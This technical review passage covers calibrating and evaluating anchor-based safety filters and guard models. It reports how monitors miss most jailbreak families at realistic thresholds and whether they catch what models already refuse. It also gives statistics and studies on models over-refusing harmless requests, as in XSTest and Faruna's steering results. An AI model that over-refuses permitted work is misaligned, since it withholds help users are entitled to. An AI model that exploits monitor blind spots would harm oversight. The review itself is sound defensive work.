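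The team set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions. On real messages from ToxicChat, MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave a lower rate, so the small sample wasn't the cause.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But with Llama 2, MTK then caught an average of only 57% of attacks, down from 96.5%. Much of its earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

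A filter can have a high AUC and still miss nearly every attack at the threshold it uses, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless messages. For one family of attacks on Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the recalibrated threshold. These attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few percent of them, where the threshold lay. On Llama 2, detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

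A threshold can also become unsuitable after launch if the language model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze a linear classifier of hidden states and its threshold, then updated the underlying language model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but more of the harmless texts cross the fixed threshold.

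In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, rescoring harmless prompts and resetting the threshold brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels. A builder should therefore keep the calibration texts and repeat step 3 after every update. A filter with an external encoder avoids this problem as long as the encoder stays the same, though an updated model may write answers that score differently.

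Users change as well. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes software that monitors for such changes, one way to decide when to recalibrate. It reports false alarm rates of 2% to 10%, so an alert should prompt a check of recent messages before anyone changes the threshold.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that nine trained guard models were usually overconfident in the probabilities they reported, so 50% is not necessarily the right threshold. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a model that is 95% confident about 100 texts and right about 80 of them has a gap of 15 points. WildGuard, the best model for prompts, had an average gap of 14.4 points across seven datasets, with a range of 4.4 to 33.8.

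Two calibration methods helped: temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples, and contextual calibration, which corrects for the bias a model shows when the input has no content. Temperature scaling worked better for responses and contextual calibration for prompts. An anchor score is a difference between distances, not a probability, so a builder who wants to show reviewers a confidence level has to estimate it from labelled texts with similar scores.

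### HoloAegis against a larger guard model

*HoloAegis*, a preprint revised in September 2026, is the most direct test of anchor geometry for text. The method turns labelled texts into vectors using a small sentence encoder not trained further for the task. It averages each cluster of safe or unsafe vectors to form an anchor, then scores each new text using the soft potential over the nearest anchors.

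The anchors come from each benchmark's own labelled data rather than being picked by hand, so the results reflect the geometry and not the quality of a word list. Using the benchmark's data also gives the method an advantage that a filter used on unfamiliar text wouldn't have.

The comparison model for HoloAegis is WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. The two performed about equally on ToxicChat. HoloAegis did better on HarmBench, with an AUC of 0.987 to WildGuard's 0.789, but worse on XSTest, with 0.625 to WildGuard's 0.982.

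The HarmBench result is hard to interpret because the preprint doesn't describe the harmless texts it compared with HarmBench's harmful requests. If they came from another source, the anchors could have separated the two groups by style or subject. The same could be true of the test in *Safety Anchor*, which compared bomb questions with film reviews. The XSTest comparison gives an advantage to the model from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's ten categories.

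HoloAegis's results also varied by category, with an AUC of 0.960 for sexual content and 0.798 for illegal acts. Illegal acts are probably harder to detect because, unlike sexual content, they have little vocabulary of their own.

The second version contains corrections and a retraction, and some of the changes are large. In the August version, the AUC for illegal acts, the category that now looks weak, was 0.949, almost as high as the 0.965 for sexual content. That version also gave two different false-positive rates at 90% recall on ToxicChat, 15.1% and 9.2%; the revised figure is 10.8%. All these numbers are provisional until another team repeats the work.

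The preprint also reports mixed results from passing doubtful cases to the larger model. This is unsurprising, because the larger model was much better on one benchmark and much worse on another. Passing on doubtful cases also can't correct errors the filter makes with high confidence. If a harmless question lies deep inside the excluded region, the filter blocks it without passing it to the larger model.

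### XSTest and why it is hard for distance

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. There are 25 of each of ten types:

- words with two meanings, as in killing a Python process;
- figures of speech, such as killing time;
- violent words with a harmless target, such as weeds;
- violent words in a harmless setting, such as a video game;
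- definitions;
- real forms of discrimination against nonsensical groups, such as grapes;
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups;
- historical events;
- private-sounding details of public bodies and figures;
- private details of fictional characters.

They then changed as few words as possible to make 200 clearly unsafe questions. "Kill a Python process" became "kill a person", for example.

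Such pairs are difficult for a distance-based filter because the safe question is often closest to its unsafe partner. Suppose each question is a vector with one dimension per word, set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise. "How do I kill a Python process?" has seven words and shares five of them with the six-word question "How do I kill a person?", so their cosine is 5/√(7 × 6), or 0.77. It shares only four words with "How do I close a frozen program?", which gives 4/√(7 × 7), or 0.57. If the question about killing a person is the unsafe anchor and the one about the frozen program is the safe anchor, the nearest-anchor rule blocks the harmless Python question. A sentence encoder narrows the gap because it has learned that processes and programs are related, but with an AUC of 0.625 it still ranks more than a third of safe-unsafe pairs in the wrong order.

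In the August version of *HoloAegis*, adding anchors lowered the AUC on XSTest from 0.796 with 30 anchors to 0.639 with 100 and 0.631 with 200. On ToxicChat, the AUC rose from 0.943 with 30 anchors to 0.959 with 300. More anchors normally fit the data more closely, but on XSTest a closer fit probably means that the anchor nearest to a held-out safe question is more often its unsafe partner. With 30 anchors, each one averages several questions, which makes the individual pairs less distinct. On XSTest, 300 anchors gave the same result as 200, perhaps because the 450 questions didn't contain any more distinct clusters.

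Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals they found to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word and misses its meaning in the sentence. The worst model in their 2023 tests, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a harmless setting. A filter with single-word anchors inherently has the same weakness.

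Their scoring rules are useful for any filter that changes answers. The rules distinguish full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. An answer that only suggests an alternative counts as a full refusal, and so would a reranker's answer about a different subject from the one in the question. Two people labelled every response by hand. A keyword search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave a refusal rate of 13.2% for GPT-4, compared with 8.4% by hand, partly because it counted as a refusal a reply that began with condolences for a dead hamster. For Llama 2, the search gave 48.4%, compared with 59.6% by hand.

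XSTest is better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. All its questions are short, in English and without earlier conversation. There are 25 questions per type, and a filter that gets all 25 right could still have a true error rate of about 11% on questions of that type (the upper 95% limit). Ruling out smaller error rates requires a larger test. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports one false alarm among 225 harmless items, a rate of 0.4% with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 2.47%. To support a claim that the false alarm rate is under 1%, a builder needs about 300 harmless texts with no false alarms.

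### How many flags are correct

Recall and the false-positive rate don't reveal how often a flag is right. That also depends on h, the share of traffic that is harmful:

share of flags that are correct = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

where r is recall and f the false-positive rate. The revised results of HoloAegis on ToxicChat, 90% recall with 10.8% false positives, give the following for 10,000 messages:

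| Harmful share of traffic | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 675 | 999 | 40% |
| 1% | 90 | 1,069 | 8% |

The filter is the same in both rows. In the second row, a human reviewer would read about 12 harmless messages for every harmful one, and automatic refusals would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong. For half of the flags to be correct at that proportion of harmful messages, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% with no loss of recall.

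Of the detectors based on a model's internals that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, the best caught 41.6% of attacks on average at a 1% false-positive target. If 1% of messages were attacks, about 30% of the messages it flagged would be attacks. A filter with this accuracy is suited to passing flagged text to a slower, better classifier, but automatic refusal would be hard to justify.

A builder can estimate what share of a service's traffic is harmful by having people label a random sample of it. A benchmark can't provide this estimate, since benchmarks often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Nor can a sample of flagged messages, because it excludes the harmful messages that the filter missed.

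### Errors that add up over a long answer

A filter that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, it will intervene in about 39% of harmless 500-token answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). To keep that figure to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless token in 50,000.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that a few high-scoring technical terms cause many of the false alarms in harmless scientific text. The paper's detector averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, and in training it scores a conversation on its eight highest-scoring windows together, so that one word can't decide the result. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised recall by about 36% relative to earlier detectors that score text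 as the model writes it.

A simpler remedy, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), is to intervene only after two flagged tokens in a row. If errors were independent and affected 0.1% of tokens, this would cut the share of harmless 500-token answers wrongly interrupted from 39% to 0.05%. The rule helps much less if errors cluster. If each wrong flag had an even chance of being followed by another, with the overall rate still at 0.1%, the share would fall only from about 22% to about 12%.

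Requiring a longer run of high scores also has drawbacks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that such a rule can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens, and that overall test scores hide this failure because test sets contain few such answers. It adds a second rule that lets a single token trigger the filter if its score is high enough. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flags didn't make the first alarm come any sooner, even with a lower threshold to match.

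The safest way to calibrate a token filter is to run it over whole harmless answers of realistic length, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only 1% of the answers exceed it. This sets the false-positive rate per answer rather than per token, and takes clustering into account without a formula. Testing should also count false positives per answer. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks an answer after every sentence, counts a safe answer as a false positive if any check flags it.

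### A blocklist, a classifier and random anchors

An anchor-set filter is worth building only if it beats simpler methods, such as a blocklist or random anchors. *HoloAegis* includes neither in its comparisons. Each method should run on the same test data, and any method that has a threshold should have it set to give the same false-positive rate.

Comparing the filter with a plain blocklist of the words in the excluded set shows how much the embedding distances add. Word lists can be hard to beat. In one test by Rao and colleagues, a keyword list detected refusals with an F1 of 0.71, and a model trained specifically for the task scored only 0.74, though WildGuard scored 0.93.

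A trained classifier shows whether the labelled texts would be more useful as training examples than as anchors. Tehabsim and colleagues made this comparison by training a simple linear classifier on MTK's 1,600 anchor prompts. These are the average shares of attacks caught across 12 families:

| Language model | Anchors, 5% target | Classifier, 5% target | Anchors, 1% target | Classifier, 1% target |
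|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 70.5% | 12.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.2% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.4% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 18.8% |

The anchors did better than the classifier on three of the four models at a target false-positive rate of 5%, but the classifier did better on three at 1%. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the acceptable false-positive rate. The anchors' lead on Vicuna at the 1% target is partly due to a looser threshold, which gave a false-positive rate of 2%, compared with 1.2% for the classifier.

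To check whether the chosen anchors carry any information about safety, the builder can compare the filter with ones built from random splits of the same anchors. Each split pools both sets and divides them at random into two new sets of the original sizes. A single random split can score well above or below 0.5 by luck, so the builder repeats the test with perhaps 50 splits. The real filter should score higher than nearly all of them. This is a sensible precaution because random directions stopped almost every attack in J-Anchor's results on Gemma 4.

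Different anchors of the right kind can also give very different results. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new anchors from the same sources, the detection rate for one attack family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. On all four models, the published settings ranked first or second by average AUC among about 50 draws. A good result from one anchor set may therefore reflect luck. A builder with a hand-picked list can repeat the calibration and test several times, leaving out a random fifth of the anchors each time, and report the range of results.

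### Reporting both kinds of error

An overall score can hide a category in which the filter performs poorly. Suppose a test contains 800 slurs, of which the filter catches 98%, and 200 illegal requests, of which it catches 58%. Overall recall is 90%. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models and found that the performance of many varied widely across risk categories. Each category therefore needs its own recall and the share of its harmless near-misses that the filter flags, along with the number of texts used to measure each. Ordinary traffic needs separate results, because a filter may do well on everyday messages but badly on near-misses.

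Repairing the filter for one attack can also weaken its detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious anchors with examples of an attack it was missing. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change didn't improve detection of the target attack, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The builder therefore has to retest every category after any change to the anchors.

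Recall can also overstate how much protection a filter adds to a model that already refuses many requests. Suppose the model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the filter flags 75 of those 80 and 8 of the 20 that the model answers. The filter's recall is 83%, but it prevents only 8 of the 20 harmful answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found this pattern in all eight harm categories it examined. Taken together, four guard models flagged refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate of answered ones.

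The test should run the model on the same prompts with and without the filter. It should count how many harmful answers to harmful requests the filter eliminates, and how many good answers to harmless requests it eliminates as well.

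## How boundaries drawn by hand go wrong, and what reduces the damage

A test measures errors only on the texts it includes. The people who choose those texts have often chosen the anchors too, so the test and the filter can have the same gaps. A filter can then meet its target and still block one group's ordinary speech, or miss most of the harmful text in another language.

### Whose seed words

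Researchers who measure social bias in embeddings often use the same method as a centroid filter, taking the direction from the average of one hand-picked word list to the average of another. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers. Some lists contained the prejudice they were meant to measure. One for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom", which builds the link between women and housework into the measurement.

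One study tested how much the choice of words matters by measuring how close six published lists of words for women lay to an average of unpleasant words. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", while another consisted of roles such as "nanny" and "socialite". The study used two sets of embeddings, one trained on reviews of romance novels and the other on reviews of history books and biographies. All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for the history reviews varied widely, so a scholar comparing the two genres would have reached different conclusions with different lists.

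Two lists meant to contrast can also be too similar. Two surname lists meant to represent Black and white Americans both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". On a 0-to-1 scale of separation, the pair scored 0.05, while lists of career words and family words scored 0.93. In a filter with several hundred anchors on each side, such duplicates would be easy to miss by eye, but a short script can find them.

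*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reproduced most of these findings with new code, because the original code was not public. Antoniak and Mimno had found that the more alike two lists are, the less variation a single direction between them explains. The replication found the same trend in newspaper and encyclopedia text, but almost none in the book reviews.

Both studies used word vectors trained on small collections of text, and neither tested a safety filter, so the size of the effect may be different in a filter. A filter's results probably still depend on the choice of lists, since CALM's success rate also changed with the language model that wrote its lists.

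The remedy is to have a second person write a list from the same definitions without seeing the first list. Suppose list A flags 40 of 1,000 texts and list B flags 45, with 25 in common. The two filters then disagree on 35 texts (15 plus 20), and whether those texts are flagged depends on who wrote the list. Reading all 35 takes about an hour and usually shows whether the definition was vague or one author forgot something.

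### Dialect, identity terms and reclaimed words

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the blocklist used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, disproportionately removed text from and about minority individuals.

Filters can remove text about a group and text by its members for different reasons. A list that includes "lesbian" as a sign of pornography also removes news and health advice for lesbians. A list can also remove what members of a group write if a listed word is mild in their dialect, or if they use a reclaimed slur among friends. An excluded region can make both errors worse because it also covers nearby words.

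The safe anchors can cause the same bias too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a filter that picks "high-quality" text for training language models by running it on school newspapers. The filter favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas, and its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Neutral anchors taken from encyclopedias and office emails could have a similar effect. Suppose two people write the same complaint, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and both versions have a cosine of 0.30 with the excluded centroid. If the safe cosine is 0.45 for the first and 0.18 for the second, subtracting it from the excluded cosine gives −0.15 and 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.1, the filter blocks only the dialect version, although both are equally close to the excluded centroid.

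These two studies concern training data and are several years old. They show how the bias can arise, but not how often a current filter makes the mistake, so each builder has to measure it. The overall false-positive rate won't reveal the bias. If 4% of users write in a dialect and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of their messages, but only 0.6% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 0.98%. The filter meets a 1% target while wrongly blocking the dialect users' messages about 17 times as often as everyone else's.

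A direct test needs matching harmless messages in both varieties, written by people who speak them, because a language model's imitation of a dialect may exaggerate its most obvious features. The builder needs about 370 messages in each variety to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level.

The people affected should also review the filter's decisions, not only its word list, because a list can look reasonable and still cover the wrong region. A workable review might go like this:

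1. Draw a random sample of blocked texts that use the dialect or mention the group, and another of texts that passed.
2. Have several members of the group label each text separately, with the surrounding conversation in view. Pay them, and let them skip abusive material.
3. Record how each person used the word (as an insult, a quotation, a report or a friendly address) as well as the verdict.
4. Count the votes of group members separately from those of other reviewers.
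5. Hold back the release if the group's error rate is above a limit agreed beforehand.

Step 4 matters because a majority vote can override the people whose knowledge the review was supposed to add. On a panel of nine with two speakers of the dialect, the other seven can outvote them every time. Antoniak and Mimno similarly warn that crowd-sourced lists can turn popular stereotypes into seed words. One member can't speak for a whole group either, because a reclaimed word may be welcome to some members and offensive to others. When reviewers from the group disagree, masking the word is safer than refusing the whole message.

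### Anchors from one language

Language models that refuse a harmful request in English sometimes comply with it in Yoruba. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested whether anchors computed from English prompts can close this gap in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, and also tried Swahili and Arabic. The method needs no examples in the other languages:

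1. Run 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and average each group's hidden states at one layer.
2. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
3. For each new prompt h, in any language, raise its component along v to a fixed level α if it is lower:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) v

If the component is 3 and α is 20, the method adds 17v. No step checks whether the prompt is harmful, so a harmless question can get the same push. These are some of the results:

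| Model | Language | Change in refusals of harmful prompts (percentage points) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yoruba | +100 | Not measured |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Igala | +100 | Not measured |
| Mistral 7B | Igala | +75 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Yoruba | +25 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Igala | +49 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hausa | +51 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | −10 | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Igala | +81 | 100% |

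Faruna claims in the abstract that harm to legitimate use stayed below 8% on Mistral and Qwen, but Qwen refused half of the harmless Hausa prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the method made the model refuse every harmless Igala prompt. The largest model has the most impressive gains, but Faruna reports no figure for harmless prompts on it. Faruna infers that this model kept its abilities because its output probabilities showed "near-zero" change, yet the reported changes of 3.5 for Yoruba and 2.6 for Igala exceed the study's limit of 2.5.

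Other figures conflict too. Llama 3 8B refused 30% of harmful Igbo prompts at the start and supposedly gained 80 points, which would bring its refusal rate to an impossible 110%.

A second version of the method takes v from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its results on Llama 3 8B suggest checking each language's drift, which Faruna measured as 1 minus the cosine between the average hidden states of harmful prompts in English and in that language. Refusals rose by 53 to 70 points in Igbo, Igala and Hausa, where drift was between 0.41 and 0.60. They rose by only 6 points in Yoruba and 20 in Swahili, where drift was 0.95, and fell by 48 points in Arabic, where drift was 0.90.

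Drift fits the results better than Faruna's explanation, which attributes the weak Yoruba result to a low starting rate of 14%, because Igala started at 16% and gained 62 points. Six languages are too few to settle the question. Calculating drift takes only a set of translated prompts, and a high value would be a good reason not to rely on English anchors. It is worth checking because in Arabic the English anchors removed protection that the model already had.

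An automatic count can treat a reply such as "I don't understand this language" as a refusal, even though the model has not recognized any danger. One person therefore labelled 128 outputs by hand. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. On the smaller models, most flagged refusals were failures to understand, so the lower rows of the table may mostly measure those failures.

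Only one person annotated the outputs, so we can't tell how much these shares depend on that person's judgement. The sample is also small. If 32 of the 128 outputs were refusals in Igala from the large model, the 95% interval around 84% would be about 68% to 93%.

Translating only the excluded anchors would create a different problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pair of guard models from the company Astroware AI. The company at first translated only the harmful half of the training data, and the guard then treated any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware AI fixed this by translating harmful prompts and their harmless partners together, into 46 languages.

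The fix is incomplete because a prompt's language is still a clue to its label. The developers describe harmful and safe examples as roughly balanced within each language, but in their own breakdown, 45% of the English examples are harmful, compared with between 25% and 36% in the other language groups. The imbalance now favors leniency toward prompts in languages other than English.

The same project uses a small anchor filter that seems to work across languages. Translation models sometimes refused to translate a harmful prompt, and a refusal in Swahili passed an English keyword check and entered the training data. The developers then embedded every translation with a multilingual encoder and discarded any whose cosine similarity to one of 16 refusal phrases, some of them not in English, was above 0.72. Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations 0.40 to 0.61. Detecting refusals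 is easier than judging harm, because refusals are similar across languages and prompts seldom resemble them.

Checking by machine was less successful. In a trial with Amharic, a model meant to verify translations rejected 29 of 30 that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers switched this verifier off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which leaves those languages with fewer checks than better-resourced ones. Speakers of each language should write both of its anchor sets, and each language should have its own threshold. Where there isn't enough text to do that, the filter can pass doubtful messages to a person instead of blocking them.

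### Harmless wording that accompanies harmful requests

A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", as well as the fraud. If the whole request becomes an excluded anchor, the harmless phrases also help define the excluded region. The invented example below has three dimensions, one for this harmless wording, one for the harmful purpose and one for other harmless wording.

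| Text | Vector | Cosine with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded anchor | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless request in the same wording | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Harmful request in other wording | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The anchor is much closer to the harmless request than to the other harmful one. Subtracting the harmless request from the anchor gives the direction (−0.2, 0.6, 0). Its cosine is −0.32 with the harmless request and 0.57 with the harmful one, so the harmful request now scores higher. CALM's paired differences work in the same way.

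Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found a similar effect in models trained to refuse. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the harmless events, then checked that GPT-4o would answer what was left, which they call a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely".

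An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of the triggers before training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. Rewording the triggers to keep less of the original lowered this to 45%. In a similar experiment with Llama 2, the ordinary questions that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This is consistent with the resemblance causing the refusals, but doesn't prove it.

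The remedy is to use the triggers themselves as harmless training examples. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca:

| Test on Llama 3 8B | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
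| OR-Bench, harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The smaller set did far better on harmless requests and slightly worse on harmful ones. Xue and colleagues write that it brought refusals below the starting level, but their table shows no such drop on any harmless test. They also counted refusals only by keywords, which is unreliable.

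The 248 examples seem to have worked because they were close to the harmful requests. When looser rewordings of the triggers replaced them, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, and the loosest rewordings raised refusals to 60%, no better than Alpaca. A builder can therefore strip each excluded anchor in the same way, score the stripped version and add it to the safe set if the filter flags it. Adding words such as "legally" while stripping is risky, because the filter could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of safety.

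### Writing both sides of the boundary

The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* apply this idea to a whole policy. They wrote 2,940 narrow subcategories, most of them types of harm, before generating any data. For each harmful one, they listed the words it shares with legitimate uses and the uses most likely to be confused with it. The entry for arson lists "accelerant" and "ignition point" as shared words, and fire investigation as a likely confusion. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless partner under these rules:

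1. Both prompts stay on the same topic.
2. Both keep the dangerous-sounding words where possible.
3. The harmless one has a legitimate purpose, chosen from nine: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, enforcement, and the origin of words.
4. The harmless one refers to real laws, cases or institutions, which a search then verifies, and contains no usable instructions.
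5. Any disguise added to one side, such as role play or an odd format, also appears on the other, so that the disguise is no clue to the label.

All versions of a pair, including translations, go into the same part of the data. A second group of harmless prompts covers everyday subjects. The developers keep this group separate because the harmless prompts in the pairs prevent "boundary" false positives, such as blocking a fire investigator, while the everyday prompts prevent "baseline" ones, such as blocking a message because its tone is rough. Of the final 1.26 million records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless prompts near a boundary and 17% are everyday prompts.

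The smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight rival guards. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the guards also differ in base model and other training data. HaloGuard's largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuard, and its developers had modeled their prompts on the training portions of both. For the larger guard, they report a false-positive rate of 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the results, so it is unclear whether it blocks more or fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one.

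The nine legitimate purposes are also mostly those of scholars, officials and professionals. A frightened tenant or a curious teenager may ask about arson for a reason that fits none of them. Anyone who reuses this method should add ordinary motives, such as fear, gossip and homework, and can take the wording from real messages that an earlier version of the filter wrongly blocked.

### Training a model on a narrow boundary

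Pairs can also teach the language model itself where to refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) set a boundary within politics. They wanted the model to refuse propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. The elections category of Llama Guard 3 is too narrow for this policy because it covers only false statements about electoral systems.

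Their method is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own responses. They told Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful prompt, checked the replies with WildGuard, then removed the instruction and trained the model on the refusals. The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Dropping those prompts would have removed what may be the hardest cases, so they retried with stronger instructions, up to four levels, until only 0.2% still lacked an acceptable refusal.

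Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulative political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised the refusal rate for XSTest's safe questions from 2% to 74%, so much of the increase in refusals was unrelated to politics.

The team also rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones on the same subject. For these, the training loss penalizes any change from the original model's probabilities, which preserves its usual way of answering. In a separate experiment, the team added about 5,000 such prompts to the refusals that had succeeded at the first attempt. On 1,539 new pairs, wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% and correct refusals from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the model answered 443 more harmless prompts and 64 more harmful ones.

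That is a gain of about seven to one when harmful and harmless requests near the boundary are equally common. If only 1% of those requests were harmful, the ratio would be nearly 700 to one. The seriousness of the harm also matters, and even that ratio might not justify the trade for instructions that could kill many people.

In another comparison, replacing harmless answers from outside data with the model's own verified answers lowered wrong refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. All this evidence comes from one topic and mainly one model. The same kind of generator wrote the training and test pairs, and the team had not finished checking for near-duplicates between them. WildGuard both selected the training refusals and scored the results, so some of its errors may have gone unnoticed.

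### Lists that age

A boundary that was right when someone drew it can become wrong as language changes, even if the list stays the same. For example, a community may reclaim a slur, an ordinary word may become a code for abuse, or a new drug may get a street name. People can also adapt their wording to a boundary once they learn roughly where it lies. A list copied from an older project may already be out of date when it is first used. Antoniak and Mimno found that seven of their 18 papers reused earlier seeds.

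They also struggled to find out which words some of those papers had used. Some lists were buried in program code, some projects gave contradictory versions, and one complete list could not be found. They recommend keeping full lists accessible, each with a unique label that links it to the experiments that used it. A filter's label should identify the anchors, the encoder and the threshold together. If the filter stores this label with every decision, a reviewer can later reconstruct why it blocked a message.

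An invented history of three versions might look like this:

| Version | Change | Harmful test texts caught | Harmless near-misses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Starting point | 412 of 500 | 60 of 300 |
| 3.2 | Five questions from fire investigators added to the safe set | 409 of 500 | 38 of 300 |
| 3.3 | New street name for a drug added to the excluded set | 418 of 500 | 71 of 300 |

The second change restores 22 harmless texts but lets through three more harmful ones. The third catches nine more harmful texts but blocks 33 more near-misses, perhaps because the street name is also an ordinary word. Because the versions are numbered, the operator can return to 3.2 within minutes and try the street name again inside a full sentence. Before each release, someone should also read the texts on which the old and new versions disagree, because many decisions can change while the totals stay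 the same.

Publishing every excluded anchor would help people evade the filter. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definitions, some examples and the change history, and to show the full list to outside reviewers who agree to keep it private.

### Appeals

A user whose message is blocked knows why they wrote it, which the filter can't measure. A useful appeal starts with a notice that names the category and offers a simple way to object. Someone who did not write the list then reads the message in context. If the objection succeeds, the operator restores the message and, with the user's consent, keeps a copy without personal details as a near-miss for either the safe set or the next test, but not both.

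Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, because most people give up or don't know they can object. Suppose the filter blocks 10,000 messages, 200 users appeal and 120 succeed. Based on the appeals alone, the share of messages wrongly blocked could be anywhere from 1.2% to over 99%. If reviewers then read a random 300 of the other 9,800 messages and find 45 (15%) wrongly blocked, there are about 1,470 errors among the 9,800. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives an estimated total of 1,590, or 16% of all blocked messages. People who are unsure of the language or wary of authority may appeal least, so the random sample should be large enough to report results for such groups separately.

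### Why draw a boundary by hand at all

López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between manipulation and legitimate political information as a normative choice that should be transparent and accountable. Other people can see that choice in a hand-written boundary, whereas in a learned one it is hidden in the labels. Antoniak and Mimno could object to "fat" in a list for ugliness because they could read the list. If the same prejudice had been in a classifier's weights, someone would have had to test for it to find it.

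Readable definitions also make disagreements more precise. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 apparent errors against its developer's own written policy and concluded that the benchmarks had mislabelled most of the supposedly missed harm. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but because the rules are in writing, an outsider with access to them and to the disputed prompts could check each verdict or argue that the rule itself is wrong.

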